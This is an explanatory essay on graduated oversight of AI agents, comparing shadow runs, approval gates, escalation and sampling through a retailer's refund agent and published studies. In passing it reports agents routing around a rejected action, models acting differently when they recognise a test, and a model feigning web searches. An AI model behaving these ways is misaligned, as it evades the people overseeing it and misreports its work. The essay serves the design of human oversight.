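# Graduated oversight of AI systems: observe-only, prepare-for-approval, exception escalation and sampling

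## The four patterns between full manual review and full automation

Graduated oversight is a way of supervising an AI system that works on someone's behalf. Four patterns lie between full manual review, where a person checks everything the system does before it takes effect, and full automation, where nobody checks its work. In observe-only, the system runs on real inputs but cannot act. In prepare-for-approval, it prepares each action for a person to approve. In exception escalation, it acts alone except in cases that meet a stated condition. In sampling, it acts alone while people check a share of the finished work.

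### Actions, reviews and errors

Most of these systems are agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools, for example to run commands or send messages. An action is a step that changes something outside the system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the word more broadly and also counts fetching information from a website as an action. The narrower sense suits oversight better, because the steps that change something are the ones that people approve, escalate or sample.

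Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to handle 2,000 refund requests a day. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the returns policy, and then either pays the refund or sends a refusal. Of these steps, only the payment and the refusal are actions.

Actions differ in consequence, meaning the loss if the action is wrong, taking into account how fully and easily someone can undo it. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a design guide for regulated settings such as public offices, Safin and Balta (2026) treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. They put drafts and pending records on one level and final submissions and payments on a higher one. By that standard, $60 of unspent store credit is less consequential than $60 sent to a bank card, and a clerk's approval does not make the card payment easier to recover.

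A reviewer who sees an action before it happens can still stop it, while one who sees it afterward can find the error, repair some of the damage and change how later cases are handled. When an agent asks for approval after it has already taken an irreversible action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". That is right for a single case, but with 2,000 similar cases a day, late review still has some value because finding an error can benefit the next day's customers.

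Reviewers can let bad actions pass or stop acceptable ones. Suppose a clerk checks all of the day's 2,000 intended actions, of which 40 are bad, and stops 30 of the bad ones. The miss rate, which is the share of bad actions that the reviewer lets pass, is 25 per cent. If the clerk also stops 98 of the 1,960 acceptable actions, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer stops, is 5 per cent. Even at that low rate, 98 of the 128 actions the clerk stopped were acceptable, because acceptable actions far outnumber bad ones. The same two rates apply when a classifier, a program that sorts cases automatically, does the stopping instead of a person.

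### The four patterns compared

| Pattern | What the system may do | What the person does | When review happens | Share of the work people see | What an error costs before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | Receive real inputs and record what it would do | Does the work as before; compares the two results | After the system's decision, which has no effect | Up to all of it | Nothing, beyond the cost of running the system |
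| Prepare-for-approval | Prepare an action, then wait | Approves or rejects each action | Before the fact | All of it | Nothing if the reviewer catches it; the full loss if the reviewer misses it |
| Exception escalation | Act alone on ordinary cases; refer the rest | Decides the referred cases | Before the fact for referred cases; never for the others | Only the cases that meet the condition | The full loss on each ordinary case, until a complaint or an audit brings it up |
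| Sampling | Act alone on every case | Checks a chosen share of completed work | After the fact | The sampled share | The loss on every bad action until one lands in the sample and the reviewer recognises it |

A single refund request shows how much depends on the choice of pattern. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The customer's photograph is genuine and the policy allows a refund. However, the warehouse sent a free replacement two days ago and recorded it in a shipping log. The agent does not consult that log, so it is about to pay a refund that it should refuse.

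Under observe-only, the agent records "pay $60" with its reasons, but the payment system accepts no instructions from it. A clerk handles the request independently, finds the replacement in the shipping log and refuses the refund. Someone later compares the two decisions and finds that the agent didn't have the shipping log. The retailer loses no money on the refund but saves no labour, since the clerks still spend about 67 hours a day on requests, at two minutes each.

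With prepare-for-approval, the agent fills in the refund and places it in a queue. The clerk sees the proposed payment, the photograph and the relevant policy clause. The agent chose this evidence and left out the shipping log, the one record that would lead the clerk to reject the refund. A clerk who doesn't open the log therefore approves the payment. The stage at which a person reviews the work also limits which errors they can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps.

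How a checkpoint is enforced also matters. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of the instruction files that people write for agents, distinguishes checkpoints enforced by the harness (the software that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls) from checkpoints that exist only because an instruction asks for them. The second kind is weaker. If a refund agent holds working payment credentials and only a line of text tells it to ask first, the refund goes out without review if the agent fails to follow that line once.

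Under exception escalation, the retailer has to specify which requests go to a clerk. Suppose it chooses any refund above $200 and any customer with three refunds in the past 90 days, and 120 requests a day meet this condition. The kettle costs $60 and the customer has no earlier refunds, so the agent pays without a clerk seeing the case. A further condition, to refer any order with a second shipment, would have caught it, but somebody would have had to think of that beforehand.

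Under sampling, the agent also pays the refund. That evening a program draws 100 of the day's 2,000 cases at random for a clerk to check, so the kettle refund has a one in twenty chance of being checked. This is poor protection against a single error. But an agent that overlooks the shipping log once will probably overlook it again, and on average the twentieth such refund is the first to be sampled. By then the retailer has paid out $1,200. If the clerk misses 25 per cent of the errors in the sample, the average rises to about 27 refunds, or $1,600, before anyone recognises the problem.

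### The levels-of-automation literature

The idea of steps between manual and automatic control is older than modern AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their manipulators from a distance, and proposed a scale of levels of automation. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant the scale to counter the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics objected that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but the book responds that the original report was never intended to provide any.

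In *Automation as alien*, an article for an aviation safety magazine, Sheridan (2014) restated the scale in nine steps. At step 1 the computer offers no help. At steps 2 to 4 it suggests alternatives, ranks them, or recommends one. At step 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at step 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From step 7 it acts by itself. It always informs the human at step 7, does so only on request at step 8, and ignores the human at step 9.

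Prepare-for-approval is step 5. It can be confused with the time-limited veto of step 6, but the two differ when clerks cannot keep up. If each refund goes out at six o'clock unless a clerk blocks it, every unread refund is paid, whereas under prepare-for-approval every unread refund is held. The veto therefore belongs with the arrangements in which the system acts alone. Exception escalation has no single step, because referred cases are handled at step 5 and the rest at step 7 or 8. Sampling is nearest to step 8, but the scale does not measure how much the person reviews, so a retailer that checks half its refunds would be at the same step as one that checks one in a thousand.

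*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lets each of four functions of a system have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This describes observe-only better than the single 1978 scale does, because the refund agent performs the first three functions without help and has no access to the fourth.

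Two phrases associated with this literature are now in general use. A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot proceed without them, and "on the loop" when it proceeds by itself while they watch and can step in. *Beyond Levels of Automation* adds "out of the loop" and treats the three as degrees of human involvement and control. The phrases are useful but coarse. Prepare-for-approval puts the clerk in the loop for every refund, but under exception escalation the clerk is in the loop for 120 requests and out of it for 1,880. A sampling reviewer who opens a case hours after the payment is on the loop only in that they can alter later refunds. Sheridan told pilots and controllers that staying in the loop "is not a binary choice", and the four patterns are one way to describe the other choices.

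### The five user roles

Among schemes for AI agents, the closest to these patterns is the one by Feng and colleagues, which defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent and can take over the agent's part. A consultant gives preferences and direction while the agent plans and executes. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. An observer can read the activity logs, but has no control other than an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues take one research request through all five levels with the same model and tools to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability.

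Prepare-for-approval corresponds to the operator level, toward the bottom of the scheme, where an agent may suggest actions but does not execute them until the user approves. Despite the similar name, it does not correspond to the approver level, where the agent settles most matters alone. That level is a good match for exception escalation, since in the essay's example the user specifies beforehand which actions need approval.

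Sampling is closest to the observer role, but a clerk who checks sampled refunds can reverse some of them and have the agent's instructions changed, while the observer described by Feng and colleagues can only shut everything down. The clerk also has a set number of cases to check, while the observer only has logs available. Safin and Balta adapt the same five roles but let their observer intervene, so the observer's powers differ even between two closely related schemes.

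Observe-only has no counterpart among the five roles, despite its similar name to the observer role. An observe-only AI system may watch and record but not act, whereas the observer is a person watching the most autonomous of the five systems, so the two arrangements sit near opposite ends of the range. The mismatch arises because the roles grade autonomy, the extent to which an agent operates without user involvement. Observe-only instead removes tools, which Feng and colleagues class under agency, the capacity to carry out an intended action. Their nearest case is an agent that runs unsupervised in the background with only a calculator. Safin and Balta's "autonomous monitor" is a little closer. It has read-only access to outside sources and might scan new legislation and post briefings to an internal dashboard. But people read and rely on those briefings, whereas an observe-only refund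 agent's decisions never reach customers.

Other recent schemes divide the range differently. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five allowed levels of autonomy for organisations. One permits recommendations only. The next, the middle level, requires human approval, a reversible action or some mitigation. It therefore covers both an agent that waits for a clerk and one that pays in store credit without asking, which the table above separates. At the level above, people handle exceptions without overseeing individual steps. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, name three common patterns: approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation when the system detects a risk signal. In the second pattern, unlike in sampling, the agent presents its results for inspection before it commits them or continues.

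Zhou and colleagues also describe autonomy as a setting of the harness that can be adjusted for each task, tool and organisational policy, so a pattern applies to a kind of action rather than to a whole system. The retailer's agent can run under all four patterns at once: clerks sample its replies about delivery dates, ordinary refunds go out under exception escalation, account closures wait for approval, and its decisions on warranty claims, which are new to it, are logged but not carried out. The right pattern for each kind of action depends largely on the action's consequences, though some laws require human oversight in any case.

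The border between two patterns can depend on how finely someone divides the actions. If the only condition for referral is a price above $200, exception escalation for refunds is the same as prepare-for-approval for large refunds and full autonomy for small ones. The two descriptions are no longer equivalent when the condition rests on a judgement, such as whether the customer's account contradicts itself, because nobody can list the referred cases in advance. Safin and Balta make the same distinction between a checkpoint, which always pauses the work at a fixed step, and an escalation, which the agent starts based on its own assessment of the case.

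Patterns can also be combined on a single kind of action. Exception escalation alone leaves 1,880 of the day's refund requests unseen by the clerks, so a retailer that wants to check any of them has to add a sample. A 5 per cent sample gives the clerks another 94 cases a day.

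## Observe-only: the system runs but cannot act

Engineers usually call the observe-only pattern shadow mode. Hospitals have published many tests of this kind and tend to call them silent trials. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names.

### How a shadow run works

An observe-only system runs on live inputs. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that runs researchers' prediction models inside the electronic medical record at Stanford Health Care. A model runs at set intervals or when a clinician does something, such as signing an order for a blood test, and it uses the record as it stands at that moment. Tests on historical data can mislead because a research database may contain entries that were not yet available when the decision had to be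 made.

The system must be able to read whatever it would read in ordinary use, but not write. As with checkpoints, telling the system not to act is a weaker safeguard than giving it credentials that don't allow it to. In *AURA* (2026), a set of agents that diagnose faults in recommender systems, every agent has read-only access to the data, and the stage that writes code works on a clone of the repository. Even a lookup can have side effects (opening a message may mark it as read), so someone has to check each tool for them.

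The system also needs a log detailed enough to reconstruct each decision. DEPLOYR saves every prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the input values. For the refund agent, a useful entry would contain the request, the records it opened, the payment or refusal it would have issued, and the version of the model and its instructions. The people doing the work should not see these entries, or the agent's decisions may influence theirs. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month test on 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which the hospital stored predicted lengths of stay where clinicians could not see them.

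Some predictions can then be compared with a clear outcome. In DEPLOYR, for example, a separate program can check whether a discharged patient returned within 30 days and attach the answer to the stored prediction. A refund has no such outcome, so the retailer has to compare the agent's decision with the clerk's.

Finally, someone has to decide before reading the log what result would justify ending the observation, because the people who built the system usually want it to pass. The retailer might require 3,000 requests, at least 200 of them above $200, with wrong payments in no more than 1 per cent of cases and no wrong payment above $500.

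Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, used shadow mode to test a monitor that looks for fabricated content in the output of a language-model agent system. The first run exposed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed, and the following 26 days were clean. Before reading the shadow data, Wu had registered the criteria for switching the monitor on. The monitor then raised no alarms in 12 days of live operation, so under the registered rules Wu had to report its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined.

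That restraint was justified because, in earlier offline tests, the monitor had detected all six known failures but none of four new ones. Days without alerts could therefore mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor missed the failures. How many error-free cases are needed to support a claim is a statistical question that also arises when sampling live work.

### The hydronephrosis trial

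The clearest published example of a shadow run preventing a bad deployment comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model the team built for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Some cases resolve by themselves and others need surgery. The model uses ultrasound images to estimate the probability that the kidney is obstructed, which the team defined as eventually needing surgery.

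The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen non-obstructed one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike AUROC, sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off for flagging a case. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-obstructed kidneys that it leaves unflagged.

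| Test | Kidneys | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | A random 20% of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, age and side of kidney added | 523 | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, image format corrected as well | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

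The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. The model's sensitivity was 100 per cent because it flagged every kidney, including all 387 that were not obstructed.

Kwong and colleagues considered three possible causes. The infants in the trial were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, against 61), a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different even after the same cropping and normalisation. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the difference in the images. The training images were processed JPEG files, while the trial images were PNG files, some processed and some not. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, AUROC rose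 to 0.85.

The 0.85 was not an independent result, because the team had found this correction by experimenting on the first trial's data. They retrained the model on the original and first-trial data together and ran it on a new set of patients, where its AUROC was 0.91. A version that used only the images reached 0.92, so the model did not need age and side.

The original test could not have revealed the fault, because its images had gone through the same processing as the training images. A shadow run tests the model together with everything that supplies its input. At 97 per cent sensitivity and 54 per cent specificity, the repaired model would still flag about 293 of the 636 unobstructed kidneys in the second trial, along with about 73 of the 75 obstructed ones, so only one flag in five would be right. The 711 cases were also less varied than 711 separate kidneys would be, since they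 came from 202 patients and the team counted repeat scans of the same kidney as separate cases.

### Smaller declines and uneven methods

Most declines are smaller. For five weeks in early 2023, Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 models that predict whether a blood test will be abnormal. Each model's AUROC was 1 to 8 percentage points lower than in tests on historical data. The team's possible explanations included changes in the patients and imperfect matching between the research database and the live record.

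*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test, at the University Hospital of Zurich, of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC was 0.65 on past appointments and 0.61 in a 13-month silent test on 5,882 new ones. The team attributes part of the decline to drift in the kinds of appointments the model received. For instance, prostate scans rose from 2 to 3 per cent of appointments in the training years to 5 per cent during the test. A few hundred appointments would have been too few to distinguish a fall of 0.04 from chance, whereas the Toronto fault would have been visible in the first few dozen scans.

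There is no standard way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 silent evaluations. These differed widely in terminology, purpose and reporting. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true at the site, and those checks varied in thoroughness. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review's corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, says some trials used measures that were not clinically useful. A supplier's statement that a product has passed a silent trial therefore means little without the protocol.

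### What a silent run leaves out

A system that cannot act has no effects to measure. Once the refund agent goes live, customers may learn that it accepts a certain kind of photograph and send more of them. Shadow running would not reveal this, however long it lasted. Corbin and colleagues describe a related effect in hospitals. If a model discourages tests with predictable results, clinicians stop ordering them, leaving the tests whose results are hard to predict. The model then appears to get worse because people followed its advice.

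A silent run also does not show how people will respond to the output. After their silent test, McMahon and colleagues had a staff member telephone patients whom the model rated as likely to miss their appointment. The model could identify patients at higher risk, but the calls had no measurable overall effect. Of the 274 patients in the group to be called, 21.9 per cent missed their appointment, compared with 22.0 per cent of 460 similar patients who received no call. Only 158 of the 274 answered the phone.

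People can also accept bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a language model that gave live advice to clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. Physicians who later reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. A silent trial with the same reviewers could have found the harmful recommendations, but it could not have predicted how many would end up in the notes.

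Comparing the agent's decisions with human decisions also has a weakness, because people make mistakes too. Suppose that in one day's 2,000 refund requests the agent is wrong on 40, and the clerks make the same mistake on 10 of those, perhaps because neither opened the shipping log. Those 10 cases count as agreement. Suppose the clerks are also wrong on 20 requests that the agent gets right. The log then shows 50 disagreements, of which only 30 are the agent's errors. The agreement rate of 97.5 per cent happens to be close to the agent's true accuracy of 98 per cent, but it misses a quarter of the agent's errors and counts 20 of the clerks' errors against the agent.

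In some disagreements, neither the system nor the human is wrong. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,370 suggestions that customer-support operators had rejected over four days, and estimated that 37.2 per cent of the rejections reflected operators' preferences or optional steps. In other cases the human has information that the system lacks. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) deals with this by having a second agent break each past operator reply into separate claims and check them against the knowledge base and customer records. The claims it cannot resolve help identify gaps in what the support agent can look up.

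Similarly, the retailer could send every disagreement and a few dozen of the agreements to a senior clerk who does not know which decision was the agent's. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss the cases where both decisions were wrong in the same way.

### Blocked actions in multi-step work

Sending output only to a log doesn't affect a model that reads a scan and returns a number, but it often disrupts an agent, because the agent's next step may depend on the result of the previous one. Suppose a customer reports a broken lamp without attaching a photograph, and the refund agent's first step would be to ask for one. In observe-only, the customer never receives the request, so no photograph arrives and the agent has nothing on which to base its second step.

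The retailer could end the case there and judge only the first step, or it could let the agent continue from whatever the clerk did. If the clerk also asked for a photograph, the agent sees the customer's reply and logs its next intended action. This covers the whole case, but it puts the agent back on the clerk's path after every step, so the retailer never sees what the agent would do after its own mistake.

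That omission matters because, as Borovkov and colleagues point out, small errors propagate over long sequences. If errors are independent, an agent that chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time from the clerk's position would complete a ten-step case without error only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The true figure could be lower, since a first mistake may lead to situations that no clerk ever created. It could also be higher if the agent notices and corrects its mistakes. Measuring step-by-step agreement with the clerks is not enough to determine whether the figure is higher or lower.

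The log also records only one of the actions the agent might have chosen for each request. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the same 50 compliance cases. An agent built on the model Sonnet reached the same decision every time in 82 per cent of cases, but used its tools in the same order in only 44 per cent. An agent built on another model, Qwen, repeated both its decision and its tool order in every case. Running the retailer's shadow agent several times on each request would show how consistent it is.

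One remedy for blocked actions is a sandbox, a copy of the real systems in which actions take effect harmlessly. The refund agent could pay pretend money and then read the changed balance. It is hard to make the copy behave like the original, particularly when the original includes customers. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI systems that help run online services, that faults testers inject into such environments may be cleaner than those that arise naturally.

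Another approach is to simulate the replies that the agent's tools would have given. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 120,000 records of employees using Codex, its coding agent. They replayed past work instead of running the new model alongside live work, but they faced the same dilemma. Rebuilding the exact outside state can be infeasible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems risks the harms the test is meant to predict. So they used a second language model to write the tool replies. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool replies, and read-only versions of network services.

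To measure realism, the team showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session in 11.6 per cent of pairs without these aids and in 49.5 per cent with all of them. A judge that could not tell the sessions apart would do so in 50 per cent. This is impressive, but the judge was itself a language model, and a plausible reply can still differ from what the real tool would have returned.

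Realism matters partly because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to label sessions as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of sessions from conventional evaluations and 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. A refund agent could likewise suspect a test if every payment fails with an error message, which is another reason to return a simulated confirmation.

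Small differences between the replay environment and the real one can still make a forecast inaccurate. In a separate part of the study, which used ChatGPT conversations, the team predicted how often a forthcoming model, GPT-5.4, would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the two environments caused most of the error.

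The remaining remedy is a small live trial, often called a canary, in which the system acts on a small part of the work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it after shadow mode and before full deployment, which should wait until people have tested the monitoring and the means of reversing the change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that such rollouts need stopping criteria set beforehand. The refund agent might handle 20 requests a day, all under $30. The retailer would then see real customers' replies and real effects on its records, while risking less than $600 a day in wrong payments. The agent is no longer in observe-only mode during this trial, and the rules for moving it out of that mode depend on the kind of work.

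### Shadow runs of language-model agents

Few published numbers come from live shadow runs of language-model agents that would otherwise have changed something in outside systems. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems for running online services. Fourteen only advise people, and six investigate with read-only access. The other two can make changes, but neither has results from a controlled comparison in production. One of the read-only systems, FLASH, diagnosed 250 real incidents in its evaluation, but it received canned replies instead of using live tools.

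The nearest examples elsewhere are only partial matches. Wu's 26-day shadow run was genuine, but it tested a monitor that only raises alarms. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a model's choice of antibiotics with clinicians' choices for 493 hospital admissions. It judged both against prescribing rules fixed in advance rather than treating the clinicians as the standard. The model's choices matched the rules more often, but the comparison was retrospective and did not measure how patients fared. *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* (Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that judge whether a blood culture is appropriate, and found high sensitivity but low specificity. Those agents assess a decision but do not carry out a sequence of actions.

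Borovkov and colleagues put a multi-step agent into production without a silent stage. They trained it on recorded operator sessions, tested it against held-out records, and then had it propose actions to operators, who accepted or corrected them.

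## Prepare-for-approval: the system proposes and a person decides

The operators in that last case were working under prepare-for-approval, because they accepted or corrected each action before it took effect. The arrangement is common. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask for a person's approval while the agent is running.

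### The approval gate

When the agent reaches an action that needs approval, the harness holds the action instead of carrying it out. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes one way to build this. The workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval application shows the request to a reviewer, and the workflow resumes when the application returns the token with the reviewer's decision.

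Not every step needs a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate in which some rules block dangerous actions, others let low-risk actions through, and a person decides everything else. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler division at a Brazilian software company. Developers confirm each file edit and each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), but the agent reads files freely, because reading changes nothing and constant confirmation would be too disruptive. Developers start in this mode and can switch to an autonomous one as they come to trust the agent.

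Products differ in how much they show the reviewer. According to Wang and colleagues, some show only a prompt to allow the action, while others show the raw command, which programmers can often judge but most other people cannot. The most informative show a file before and after the change, or explain why an action is risky. AWS recommends giving the reviewer the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences. Even this information would not expose the mistake in the kettle refund, because the agent never opened the shipping log. The approval screen would have to fetch the log independently of the agent.

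In the simplest design, the person either approves or rejects the proposal. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the person edit it, so a clerk could change a $60 refund to $40 without sending the case back. Many products also offer "always allow", which turns one decision into a standing rule. AWS advises limiting any such rule to a specific command or resource, and never issuing one that covers every future action of a type.

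*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. If a clerk rejects a card refund and the agent then issues store credit, the customer still gets money that the policy does not allow, so the second attempt has to go to a clerk too. The details of an action can also change after a person approves it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends binding each approval to the exact details the reviewer saw and checking again if they change.

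The record should contain the reviewer's identity, the proposed action, the decision, and the times when the request arrived and the reviewer answered. The two times show how long each decision took.

AWS recommends a time limit on each approval request. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back on a safe default. The usual default is to block the action. That suits refunds, because the retailer keeps the money while the customer waits. It is a poor default for freezing an account that a thief is using, because the customer loses more with each hour of delay. The retailer therefore has to choose a default for each kind of action. It also needs enough clerks to answer requests in time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene"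 among the ways agent systems fail.

### Single actions, batches and plans

Most products prompt the user to approve one command or tool call at a time. Wang and colleagues observe that these prompts also tend to provide the least information, and that a single coding task can produce dozens of them.

In a batch, the reviewer decides on several actions together. A clerk who sees 20 proposed refunds side by side may notice that three go to the same address, which is hard to see one prompt at a time. But one click approves all 20, so a bad refund can go through with 19 good ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) favours batches that correspond to a logical unit of work, because related actions are easier to evaluate together.

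Reviewing a plan before the system acts lets a person correct a misunderstanding early, but many of the details that could be wrong do not exist yet. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, in a simulated environment. The study varied how much people took part in planning and in step-by-step execution. Taking part helped them repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also took more mental effort and did not make people's trust match whether the result was correct. The paper suggests that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong.

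People may also rely on a plan when they review finished work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they relied heavily on the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. In the refund example, a clerk could approve the plan "check the order, check the policy, pay the refund" and still not know which records the agent opened when it checked the order.

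A compromise is to have the system pause for checks partway through a task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checkpoints to minimise expected total time, balancing time spent checking against time spent redoing work when people find an error late. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54 per cent less time with these checkpoints than with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The test did not compare checkpoints with approval of every step. It also used tasks that people could redo, unlike a payment that has left the bank.

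### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports how users of its coding agent responded to real approval requests. They approved 97 per cent of prompts about single actions but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

An approval rate of 97 per cent does not by itself show that people have stopped reading. In the refund example, 40 of the day's 2,000 proposals are bad, so a perfect clerk would approve 98 per cent. So would a clerk who rejected 40 at random. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, but reads the figure as a sign that many users click by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

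The figure for plans suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. It does not show that they catch more errors, because rejecting a plan is also the usual way to ask for a different approach. A user may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste, but has little to disagree with when asked to approve listing the files in a folder.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command.

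User review can fail because prompts are turned off or unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, actions went ahead by automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. A few reports fell into both groups.

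### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approval did no damage. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

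The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, so both missed 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but some of it could have another cause, because Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command. If the testers who clicked fastest were the most likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group would have contained more careless people from the start. Fatigue explains only part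 of the low blocking rate, since even testers near the start of a session missed about five dangerous commands in six.

Chance is a minor concern with this many testers, because a 95 per cent confidence interval for the human result runs from about 12 to 16 per cent. The setting is a bigger concern. The testers had no code, data or customers of their own at risk, so a developer working on a live database would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers read more carefully than they otherwise would. They were also trying to finish another task when the prompts appeared, as most developers are, unlike a clerk whose whole job is to review refunds.

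Anthropic makes both the product and the classifier, and it used the result to support making auto mode the default. The announcement gives no false-alarm rates from the experiment, so readers cannot compare how much harmless work each side would have stopped. The choice of commands may also have favoured a classifier designed to recognise destructive ones. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they are good reasons not to apply the 13.6 per cent figure to other reviewers and other work.

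### Higher catch rates in other experiments

Two other experiments from 2026 found that people caught far more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive ones.

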